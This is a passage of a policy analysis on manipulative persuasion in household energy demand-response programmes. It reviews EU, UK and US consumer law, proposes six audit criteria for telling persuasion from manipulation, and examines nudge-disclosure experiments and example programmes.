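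Annex I is a blacklist of practices that would be unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator would only have to show that a company had used one. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš) counts 62 practices, ten of them dark patterns. They include giving a false impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option seem like the only one. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) adds fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The Next Web's *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions pre-ticked add-ons.

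Several of these fit energy apps closely. A screen that asks "Leave your neighbours to carry the load?" presents refusal as the wrong choice. A chatbot that keeps offering reasons to continue after a customer has typed "stop the event" pushes her to reverse her decision. The hidden override would probably count as making refusal complicated, though a company could say that the three screens were careless, not deliberate. Article 10's general ban would still apply, because it concerns the design's likely effect.

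The blacklist is less useful for opt-out enrolment. A pre-ticked box for remote control on a thermostat's set-up screen might count as an add-on. A letter announcing a new tariff is not an interface, and if it clearly explained the price and how to opt out, neither the blacklist nor the general rules would obviously forbid it.

The 2005 directive protects people who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Article 5(3) of the proposal would refer to disability, age, credulity, or "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's situation and not only from belonging to a category. A family that cannot pay its bills or a man whose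 wife has just died could qualify as vulnerable. The conscientious woman almost certainly could not, because her dread of disapproval is neither a misfortune nor grave, even though software could use it to influence her every week.

**Personalised prices.** Article 13 would ban prices based on profiling that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only where the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to process extra personal data to find out. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this makes the ban narrower than the headlines suggest. But an energy supplier may know more about its customers than most shops do, because it may hold records of arrears and of customers who depend on medical equipment. If its software charged those customers more at the peak, the supplier would struggle to claim that it didn't know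 they were vulnerable.

The rule would probably not cover OhmConnect's practice of paying its most responsive households less. Those households were not vulnerable in the proposal's sense, and a court would first have to decide whether a reward, which the company pays out, counts as a price. A separate rule on "dynamic pricing", where prices move with demand, does not appear to cover electricity tariffs. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) describes it as covering cultural and sporting events.

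**AI agents.** Article 26 concerns software that can make decisions with legal effect for its user, such as entering a contract, without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by the law firm William Fry, explains that on first use the customer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet criteria she sets, or none. She could change this setting at any time. If the company that provides the agent receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask her to confirm, whatever setting she chose.

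This rule could matter a good deal for aggregators. Suppose an app is allowed to choose a household's tariff and enrol it in programmes, and a utility pays the app's company for each enrolment. The app would have to disclose the payment and get the household's consent each time. A thermostat that only changes the temperature makes no contract, so it would probably be outside the rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers software that accepts a demand-response event on a household's behalf in return for a reward, since that might create rights on both sides. The definition does not require machine learning, so a simple program with fixed rules might also be covered.

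### What critics find missing

Critics of the proposal disagree about whether it does too little or too much. BEUC supported it just before publication. BEUC had earlier asked, in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), for fairness by design and by default, and for a new definition of the average consumer that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online. In its *Policy Brief DFA* (2026), DSA Observatory wanted the law to state that exploiting a person's digital vulnerability breaches a trader's professional duties. Such a rule would have come closest to covering the message to the conscientious woman.

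According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. But the ban in Article 12 covers only minors and the use of sensitive data, such as health data. A record of which text messages a woman has followed is not clearly sensitive in that sense.

Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal leaves too much to consumers. Article 17 recognises that features such as streaks can encourage compulsive use, but mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered having attention-maximising features turned off by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models. The evidence on thermostats supports her objection, since most owners never return to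 their settings. She also thinks companies could use an off switch to defend a feature that would otherwise count as manipulation. The journalist Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, similarly warns that one of the rules could become the new cookie banner.

Sibony and colleagues criticise the Commission's power to extend the blacklist because it covers only digital practices. Only new legislation could extend the list to cover more doorstep sales tactics or misleading letters. This gap matters for utilities, which still recruit by post. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, written for a trade association of technology companies, Peters (2026) objects instead that the proposal repeats existing law. This is partly true, since the 2005 directive already bans much deceptive design. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that but replies that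 the practices have still spread under rules that require complex assessments to prove unfairness.

Albert and colleagues complain that the law focuses on single decisions, while designs wear people down over months. The proposal partly addresses this by confirming that continuing to use a service counts as a decision. A regulator could therefore examine why a household stayed in a programme each summer, as well as how it joined, but would still need to see the whole series of messages.

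### Consent in energy law

Energy law mostly concerns whether the household agreed, and pays little attention to how a company persuaded it.

The European Union's 2019 Electricity Directive entitles customers to sign up with an aggregator without their supplier's permission, and governments must ensure that aggregators fully inform customers of the terms. Because the directive treats aggregation as a contract, a company would struggle to enrol a household by treating its silence as consent. Suppliers must also get each customer's consent before moving her to a dynamic-price contract, meaning one that follows wholesale spot prices. The Sacramento critical-peak tariff would not qualify because the utility fixed its prices in advance, so this rule alone would not prevent a European supplier from making such a tariff the default.

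The EU has been preparing a more detailed network code on demand response for several years. The draft that ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, sent to the Commission in March 2025 covers topics such as how aggregators enter markets and how to calculate baselines. Fairer baselines would help households that earn rebates, but the draft does not regulate the wording of a prompt or the position of an override button.

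A law can openly dispense with consent, as Germany's does. Since 2024, network operators there have been able to limit the power of newly installed heat pumps and car chargers when a local grid is overloaded. Owners cannot opt out, but they pay lower network charges and always keep at least 4.2 kW per device. People may reasonably object to this compulsion, but it does not rely on their failing to notice a contract term, and voters can debate the published limit.

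The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced Britain's version of the EU directive but kept its main test of whether a practice is likely to change the average consumer's decision. The false warning and the hidden override would therefore be treated much as they are under the directive. The Act also lists a consumer's circumstances among the sources of vulnerability, and the competition authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

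Electricity suppliers must also treat households fairly under the licences that Ofgem enforces. An aggregator that supplies no electricity doesn't need a supply licence, so it doesn't have this duty. The Energy Act 2023 gave ministers the power to close this gap by licensing companies that control household load, and in 2024 the government consulted on licence conditions that would cover consumer protection as well as cybersecurity. Until aggregators are bound by such a licence, a supplier and an aggregator could send the same household the same prompt under different duties. Rules for devices give households some protection. Car chargers, for example, must let their owners override scheduled charging.

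**The United States.** No federal rule sets out how a thermostat programme must obtain consent or provide an override. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, so the false blackout warning would be deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

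The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, which makes the $450,000 argument stronger under American law than under the AI Act. It also says that emotional distress ordinarily does not make a practice unfair, so the conscientious woman's guilt would count for little.

American rules on leaving a service mostly concern payments. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires a simple way to stop recurring charges, but a thermostat programme pays its members and charges them nothing. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down an FTC rule that would have made cancelling as easy as signing up. Under California's privacy law, agreement obtained through dark patterns is not consent. That rule covers permission to use a customer's data, such as her thermostat readings, but does not directly cover permission to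 change the temperature.

States have more detailed rules on tariffs. A 2005 federal standard, which states had to consider but did not have to adopt, calls on utilities to offer time-based rates to customers who request them. California lets its regulator make time-of-use tariffs the default for customers of the large private utilities, subject to several conditions. Customers must first have a year of detailed usage data, and for the following year their total bill may not exceed what they would have paid on the old tariff. Customers with medical allowances must give affirmative consent before being moved. Once a year, the utility must show customers what they would expect to pay on each available tariff. These conditions address most of the objections to the Sacramento default, which was run by a publicly owned utility that this law does not cover.

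A 2023 Texas law on residential demand response requires the state's programme not to affect the critical needs of vulnerable people. That requirement would be a reason to exclude some homes from an event, but it does not help a healthy family that entered a sweepstakes and forgot that its thermostat was enrolled.

### What falls between the tests

The table applies the main rules to the three cases.

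| Rule | What a regulator must show | Prompt | Opt-out enrolment | Hidden override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Distorted behaviour and likely significant harm | Banned only if someone could be badly hurt | Almost always allowed | Almost always allowed |
| 2005 directive | Unfairness likely to change a decision | False warning banned, true message usually allowed | Allowed if clearly explained | Probably banned if the contract gives a right to override |
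| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | An interface likely to deceive or manipulate, or a blacklisted practice | False warning banned, true message uncertain | Allowed if clearly explained | Probably banned |
| EU Electricity Directive | Missing consent | Not covered | Banned for spot-price contracts | Not covered |
| US FTC Act | Deception, or substantial injury | False warning banned, true message allowed | Allowed if clearly explained | Possibly unfair |

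Tests of harm miss most energy prompts because each household loses so little. Tests of distorted choice cover false statements and obstructive screens, but a regulator must identify a decision and show that the company changed it. Consent rules don't require proof of harm or of a changed decision, but they mostly stop applying once a household has joined.

A thermostat that drifts upward by a tenth of a degree a day can escape all three. No single day's change does any harm. The household never sees an on-screen choice that a regulator could call distorted, and it may have agreed to "small adjustments" years ago. The best argument against the practice would be that the company misled customers by not telling them the final temperature when they signed up.

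The law is even less likely to cover targeting based on susceptibility when the messages are true. It protects people who are vulnerable because of age, illness or poverty, but a tendency to give in to the third reminder does not count as a legal vulnerability. The Digital Fairness Act's ban on interfaces that manipulate is the provision most likely to cover such targeting, if courts interpret "manipulate" broadly.

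Consumer law is also designed for companies that want to sell people something. Its most specific protections concern extra charges, unwanted subscriptions and exaggerated reasons to buy. Regulators can sometimes extend the general rules to cover lost comfort and attention, but they would have to argue each case, and few customers will complain about losing a dollar's worth of cool air.

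## Criteria for telling persuasion from manipulation

Most energy prompts cause each household a loss too small for the law to treat as harm, so utilities, auditors and regulators need criteria that do not depend on proving harm. The criteria must also work without an agreed definition of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein doubts that a precise definition could capture the everyday idea, but thinks an approximate one is enough to identify the forms that governments should regulate.

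Six criteria can help tell persuasion from manipulation. Three must be met for a company to say it relied on persuasion: its claims are true, refusing and leaving are as easy as joining, and it does not target people's susceptibility. The other three are that the effect survives disclosure, that informed participants would join again, and that the system's objective includes more than kilowatt-hours. Failing one of these only raises suspicion, because innocent programmes sometimes fail them too.

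### Necessary criteria

**Claims and deadlines are true.** This criterion comes from the accounts that treat manipulation as trickery. An auditor can randomly sample a season's messages and compare each claim with the company's records, such as the grid forecast at the time and the meter readings used in a comparison. If 2% of messages contain a false claim, a sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one. The company fails if it knew that a claim was false or could easily have found out. An honest error in a baseline is excusable unless the company never checked its baselines.

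A message can contain only true sentences and still pressure readers through guilt or leave them with a false impression, so the auditor should also ask a few hundred readers what they took it to mean.

**Refusing and leaving are as easy as joining.** This criterion comes from research on dark patterns. A program can fail it without hiding anything, because, as Klenk points out, people caught in a roach motel (a design that is easy to enter but hard to leave) often know what is happening to them. An auditor can compare how many steps and how much time ordinary customers need to join and to leave.

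Taken literally, the criterion that leaving should be as easy as joining would rule out every opt-out programme, because customers join by doing nothing and leaving always takes some effort. It is fairer to compare the effort of leaving with the effort of joining by choice. If a utility would accept a text message from someone who wanted to join, it should accept one from someone who wants to leave. The exception is a customer who knowingly accepts a binding adjustment, usually for a higher payment. The criterion also does not rule out a false blackout warning beside an "end event" button that works perfectly, since a customer who believes the warning will not want to press the button.

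**The software does not target people by their susceptibility.** This criterion is based on Rudinow's definition of manipulation, which includes playing on a supposed weakness. The auditor requests all the data the software uses to choose messages and checks whether each item shows that the content is relevant or that the person tends to give in. For example, owning an electric car makes a charging tip relevant, whereas the number of reminders a woman ignored before she gave in shows only how to wear her down.

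Software can infer a weakness from innocent-looking data, so the auditor should also compare which messages different customers received. Suppose that, among homes with the same electricity use, 30% of customers over 75 receive messages about letting their neighbours down, compared with 10% of younger customers. The company would then have to explain the difference. The criterion wrongly counts a message as manipulative when the customer asked for it, for example by telling the app that she always ignores two reminders and would like a third. It also misses manipulative messages that everybody receives.

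### Criteria that raise suspicion

**The effect survives disclosure.** Strudler thinks an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of it. If a saving disappears as soon as customers learn how the company produced it, the company has very little defence. A partial loss is harder to interpret. For example, telling people about a gradual thermostat change may make them notice warmth they would otherwise have got used to.

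**Informed participants would join again.** Manipulation replaces people's own choices with somebody else's, so it matters whether they would make the same choice once they knew the facts. At the end of a season, a company could tell a random sample of participants how many events it ran, what they earned and how it chose their messages, then ask whether they want to join again or leave, with neither answer pre-selected.

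In Steffel, Williams and Pogacar's *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), 817 American adults imagined choosing energy-saving upgrades for a flat. The upgrades were either included unless the tenant removed them or left out unless the tenant added them. The landlord explained how this default would affect people's choices, either before or after they chose. Participants then rated how much they would like to deal with him again on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.71 when he explained beforehand and 3.95 when he explained afterwards.

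People who do not answer must not be counted as approving. If a company asks 1,000 participants, 600 answer and 480 of those would rejoin, it can report 80% approval, but the true share could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, depending on the 400 who did not answer. The criterion also fails some honest programmes, because people may leave when they find that $12 a summer is not worth the bother. Conversely, a programme may pass because a season of alarming messages has changed what its customers think they owe the grid.

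**The system's objective includes more than energy savings.** This criterion comes from Klenk's indifference account. If a system is rewarded only for savings, its objective doesn't distinguish between honest and manipulative ways of achieving them. An auditor can read the written objective and its limits, then check the logs to see how often a limit or penalty changed what the software sent. If that never happened in a season, either every message was harmless or the safeguard was too weak to matter. The criterion can wrongly flag a utility that chooses among three honest tips by their savings alone. It can also pass a system that has a small penalty for misleading readers, though that system may just send a reproach instead of a false alarm.

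Klenk objects when philosophers use lists like this one to define manipulation. A list that joins several flawed criteria with "or" inherits the flaws of each, and it does not explain what the different kinds of manipulation have in common. The objection has less force when the criteria are used only as evidence of manipulation, just as a doctor can use several imperfect tests for a disease without claiming that any of them defines it.

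### What happens when researchers disclose a nudge

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that defaults "typically work best in the dark". Several experiments have since tested this claim, mostly by adding a sentence that tells people about the default.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times* to fill in a hypothetical form about end-of-life medical care. For five treatments, such as dialysis or a feeding tube, either comfort or longer life was already ticked. Half of the participants learned this before they started. They also learned that other people had received the opposite form, so that nobody would mistake the ticks for medical advice.

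In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each in real money and asked how much of it they would give to a fund that cancels carbon emission permits. One group saw no default, and four groups saw a default of €8. Three of those four also read that the default might influence them, that its purpose was to encourage higher contributions, or both.

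Steffel and colleagues ran seven experiments. In one, they offered free hot chocolate at a university. It came either with or without whipped cream by default, and people could ask for the other option. The researchers sometimes put up a sign explaining the default and its intent. The table shows how much difference a default made.

| Experiment | What people chose | Default's effect, undisclosed | Default's effect, disclosed |
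|---|---|---|---|
| Loewenstein and colleagues | Comfort over longer life, average of five treatments | 16.7 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Steffel and colleagues, hot chocolate | Whipped cream | 94 percentage points | 88 percentage points |
| Steffel and colleagues, four other experiments combined | Data sharing, extra surveys, upgrades to a flat | 1.16 standard deviations | 1.29 standard deviations |
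| Bruns and colleagues | Euros for cancelling permits | Higher contributions | No significant change |

Loewenstein and colleagues reasonably conclude that defaults still influence choices when they are disclosed, but the effect on the five treatments was about two-fifths smaller with disclosure. It was then statistically significant only for dialysis and for the average of all five. In an earlier working paper, Bruns and colleagues described their result as somewhat inconclusive for a disclosure that mentioned only the default's possible influence.

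Michaelsen (2024) reviewed this research in *Transparency and nudging* and found that in most studies, disclosing a nudge did not significantly reduce its effect. Among tests of defaults with real stakes, he found one exception, in which the share of people giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% when the default was disclosed. Some messages had the opposite effect. For example, Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) report in *Transparent by choice* that volunteering the information increased compliance with online defaults.

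The evidence on comparisons with other people is more limited. Disclosure did not change the effect of comparisons that encouraged giving to charity or choosing healthier snacks. It weakened the effect of one that steered people towards a riskier lottery, so disclosure may matter more when people doubt that the nudge serves their interests.

None of these experiments resembles a summer of energy messages. Most concern a single choice, and the hot chocolate study is the only field experiment among the tests of defaults with real stakes. *Defaults at Work* (2025) noted that nobody had yet tested disclosure in a real workplace. Field studies can also disclose too little. In *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*, a 2019 field experiment, the researchers announced that they wanted to help customers choose healthily, but not that they had rearranged the food. Sales of fresh fruit held up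 after the announcement.

### Why survival does not prove innocence

A person may know about an influence and still be unable to correct for it. Steffel and colleagues think that a default leads people to look first for reasons to keep it, and that these early reasons weigh more than later ones. In one experiment, a landlord's disclosure made people choose fewer premium upgrades, an average of 4.88 instead of 6.12, so they had evidently understood what he wanted and resisted it. Yet the difference in choices between people who had upgrades included by default and people who did not was as large as without the disclosure. Defaults also still affected choices when the landlord said he wanted a tax break, so a default's effect after disclosure cannot show that whoever set it has good motives.

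Asking people to say why they preferred one option or the other did reduce the effect. For an opt-out tariff, that question is a better test than a disclosure. A utility could ask it of a random sample of customers who never replied to its letter and see how many would choose the tariff.

People may also not take in the disclosure. Michaelsen cites several studies in which about half of the participants or fewer correctly answered simple multiple-choice questions about it. In two other studies, about a third of people noticed a pre-selected option without any disclosure, and almost 60% noticed it with one. Such a trial compares partly aware people with slightly more aware people, so it would probably find no difference even if full awareness mattered a great deal.

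The disclosure can also influence people itself. In an experiment that Michaelsen describes, a disclosure had a nominally larger effect than the default it disclosed. According to *Nudgeability*, a review of what makes people susceptible to nudges, students in a hypothetical exercise were more likely to keep pre-selected courses if they learned that the university had selected them. They may have taken the selection as advice. If a trusted utility signs its disclosure, its name could add as much influence as the explanation removes, and the nudge would appear to survive disclosure.

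Open pressure easily passes a disclosure test because nothing about it is hidden. Klenk repeats an example in which an estate agent bakes cookies before a viewing, and buyers are charmed even though they know why. Customers who know an app is nagging them may likewise give in to the ninth reminder. Lies can also pass. Suppose a message says, "We mention blackouts because worried customers use less," and adds that one is likely tonight when it is not. Readers would know the technique but still believe the false warning.

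Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation is hidden by definition, a company can end it by publishing a notice, leaving customers to protect themselves. So passing a disclosure test should never excuse a false claim or a blocked exit.

### How many households a disclosure test needs

Suppose a utility divides customers at random into three groups. The first gets no message, the second gets an ordinary comparison with similar homes, and the third gets the same comparison with an added sentence: "We are sending you this because people tend to use less when they see what others use." Compared with no message, the ordinary comparison saves 0.40 kWh per household in an event, and the version with the added sentence saves 0.34 kWh. So 85% of the saving remains when customers are told why they got the message, and the other 0.06 kWh seems to depend on their not knowing.

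Households differ for many reasons that have nothing to do with messages. If the standard deviation between them is 1.5 kWh, the number needed in each group is:

households = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² ÷ 0.06² = 9,800

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false finding to 5% if there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 0.06 kWh. Showing that the hidden message saves any electricity would take only about 220 households per group. The disclosure test needs about 44 times as many because the saving is nearly seven times the gap between the two versions, and the number of households needed grows with the square of that ratio.

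A trial with 500 households per group would have about a one in ten chance of detecting the gap. Even if it measured the gap as exactly 0.06 kWh, the plausible range would run from a loss of 0.25 kWh, more than half of the saving, to a gain of 0.13 kWh. A company could truthfully report "no significant difference" despite having learned almost nothing. With 9,800 households per group, the same measurement would put the loss between 0.02 and 0.10 kWh, so at least three-quarters of the saving would remain.

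The experiments with students have the same weakness. Bruns and colleagues had about 43 people in each group, so they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The gap in the energy example is 0.04 standard deviations.

A utility with several hundred thousand customers has enough for a proper trial, and it can use fewer households by averaging over several events. If the variation were purely random from evening to evening, fifteen events would reduce the number needed to about 650 households per group. The actual number would be higher because some households always use more than others.

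The result also depends on how many people understood the added sentence. If only half of the third group understood it, and the others saved 0.40 kWh as before, those who understood must have saved 0.28 kWh to bring the average down to 0.34. For them, 70% of the effect remained, compared with 85% for the whole group. The utility can estimate understanding in a separate pre-test. It should not drop the people who misunderstood, because, as Michaelsen warns, removing people from only one group makes the groups differ in other ways.

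The company should publish its pass mark before the trial and bear the burden of proof. It might promise that at least half of the saving will remain, and pass only if the whole plausible range for the remaining share lies above that mark. The trial with 9,800 households per group would pass and the one with 500 would not, so a company would gain nothing by running a small trial.

### Five programmes

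The table applies the criteria to programmes from China, the United States and Austria.

| | Beijing messages | Sacramento opt-out tariff | Texas sweepstakes | Colorado event | Austrian rewards taken back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | Probably pass | Pass | Close call | No known false claim | Pass |
| Easy exit | Unknown | Pass | Probably pass | Fail | Unknown |
| No targeting on susceptibility | Close call | Pass | No sign of it | No sign of it | Pass |
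| Survives disclosure | Untested | Partly | Probably fail | Does not apply | Untested |
| Would join again | Unknown | Probably pass | Fail for some | Unknown | Unknown |
| Objective beyond kWh | Pass | Does not apply | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Verdict | Probably persuasion | Not manipulative for most households | Manipulative where people overlooked the remote control | Compulsion, perhaps after manipulation at sign-up | Close call |

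The objective behind the Beijing messages passes because the software also weighed whether a suggestion was feasible and relevant. Its use of the students' psychological answers is a close call because the published results do not show whether it used them to help students or to exploit their weaknesses.

Sacramento's enrolment only partly meets the disclosure criterion, because some households left after a reminder. It is harder to judge whether the enrolment was manipulative for the roughly one in twenty households that stood to lose more than $50.

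Whether the Texas offer was manipulative depends on how clearly it described the remote control. Every statement in it may have been true, so checking only for truth would not have revealed the problem.

In Colorado, the failed exit shows compulsion. Whether there was also manipulation depends on what Xcel Energy let people believe when they signed up.

The Austrian points are the hardest to judge. Nearly everyone dislikes losses, so the method doesn't single anyone out and passes the targeting criterion. The households also knew the rules, but Kirchler and Gottweis did not run a disclosure test. Some cases will remain unclear however much testing is done. If Shlomo Cohen is right that manipulation has no sharp boundary, a criterion that always gave a firm answer would be misleading.

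### Rival proposals

In the SHAPE framework, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues list a dozen reasons why influence might be unethical, grouped under secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity (serving someone else's interests). They treat influence as acceptable unless it has a property that makes it wrong, and admit that their categories overlap and may be incomplete.

SHAPE covers privacy, which the six criteria leave out. A company might use one household's meter readings to influence another, or watch millions of homes closely enough to learn how to influence them. Both raise privacy questions even if every message is true and households can freely opt out, so an auditor should check privacy separately.

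SHAPE, however, is too broad to serve as a test for manipulation. It lists offers that change an option's appeal, which would include every rebate, and influence that serves outside interests, which would include almost all demand response. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues say only that such influence may be wrong, and they give no measurements or thresholds for deciding when it is.

Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching the last mile?*, wrote a more concrete guide for a chatbot that supports people recovering from a stroke. Their table contrasts a nudge with a manipulative version under six principles:

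- **Autonomy:** asking whether the patient wants to exercise now or later, against warning that her recovery will fail unless she starts now.
- **Transparency:** mentioning the rehabilitation plan behind a reminder, against giving an order without a reason.
- **Truthfulness:** explaining what a questionnaire is for, against inventing a figure about how many patients never skip their exercises.
- **Proportionality:** claiming that medication helps, against promising that it will prevent another stroke.
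- **Vulnerability:** offering a shorter session to a tired patient, against telling her that she is failing her family.
- **The user's goals:** referring to a target that she set, against imposing one.

This table is practical enough for a copywriter to use right away. Proportionality is also a useful addition to the truth criterion, because a prompt that says "your dishwasher could stop a blackout" exaggerates the effect of one appliance even when a blackout is possible.

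Two of the principles fit electricity less well. Exercise benefits the patient, whereas a household often cuts its use for other people's benefit. An honest request to help the grid is not manipulative just because it matches no goal that the customer has set. And if an unexplained order counts as manipulation, so does a curt text that says "Please use less from 5 to 8." The table's criteria also apply to only one sentence at a time. Klenk notes that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation, and that only its origin and purpose distinguish the two. Software could therefore pass every row while sending the shorter-session offer to whoever finds it hardest to refuse.

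The simplest alternative is publicity. Thaler and Sunstein borrowed a version from the philosopher John Rawls, under which an institution should not adopt a policy that it would be unwilling to defend in public. The test is easy to apply and rules out a good deal of manipulation, since few utilities would publicly admit to choosing a message's recipients because they are easily made to feel guilty.

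Publicity is a weaker criterion when a company is not embarrassed by its methods, or when it describes them too generally to help anyone. A customer who reads "we use behavioural techniques" learns nothing about the particular message she received. In 2011 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, argued that covertness should be one of the main criteria for judging an intervention. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, the committee preferred telling people directly but accepted an intervention that a perceptive person could notice. That lower standard fails for personalised software because even the most perceptive customer sees only her own message. Publicity therefore works best as a first screen, before anyone pays for a trial.

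### What strict criteria cost other people

Demand response protects third parties, so strict rules could harm them. If disclosure reduces the saving per household from 0.40 to 0.34 kWh, a programme with 100,000 households saves 6,000 kWh less per event, an average of 2 MW over three hours. Someone else has to generate that electricity or go without it.

The utility can usually replace the loss honestly. In the Canadian trial, a household under central control cut about 0.47 kWh an hour, so about 4,200 such homes would make up the 2 MW. Those homes had electric heating and other large devices, so a utility elsewhere might need more of them. The utility could also pay households for the 6,000 kWh. At the dollar per kilowatt-hour that Portland General Electric pays, that would cost $6,000 per event, plus whatever the utility paid to people who did nothing because of baseline errors.

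Hiding a method can also make customers less willing to take part if they find out. Steffel and colleagues found that people were less willing to deal again with a landlord who explained himself only afterwards. In the disclosure example, the hidden message saves more at first, but if discovering it led more than 15% of households to leave, the utility would save less from then on than if it had been open from the start. Openness may even help recruit households. In *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*, telling shoppers about a pre-filled, climate-friendly grocery cart made them substantially more willing to accept it.

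On an ordinary evening, requiring messages to be true gives up more electricity savings than requiring disclosure. In the invented example of three messages, a false blackout warning saved 0.12 kWh more per household than an honest estimate, or 12,000 kWh across 100,000 homes. Because no blackout threatens on such an evening, other people lose only the cost of supplying that power, which is $1,200 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Sending the false warning would avoid that cost but leave 45,000 more people with a false belief. When a blackout does threaten, the same warning is true, so the truth requirement gives up no savings.

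The objection is strongest between these extremes. Suppose operators put the chance of a blackout at 5%. "There is a small risk tonight" will persuade fewer people to use less electricity than the false claim "Blackout tonight", and people may die if the lights go out. Philosophers who think manipulation is wrong but can be outweighed would in principle allow the lie if no honest method were available. A utility that has signed up enough automatic devices, or offered a high enough reward, will seldom lack an honest method. If it does, a government can openly impose a temporary limit on large devices, as German law allows on overloaded local grids.
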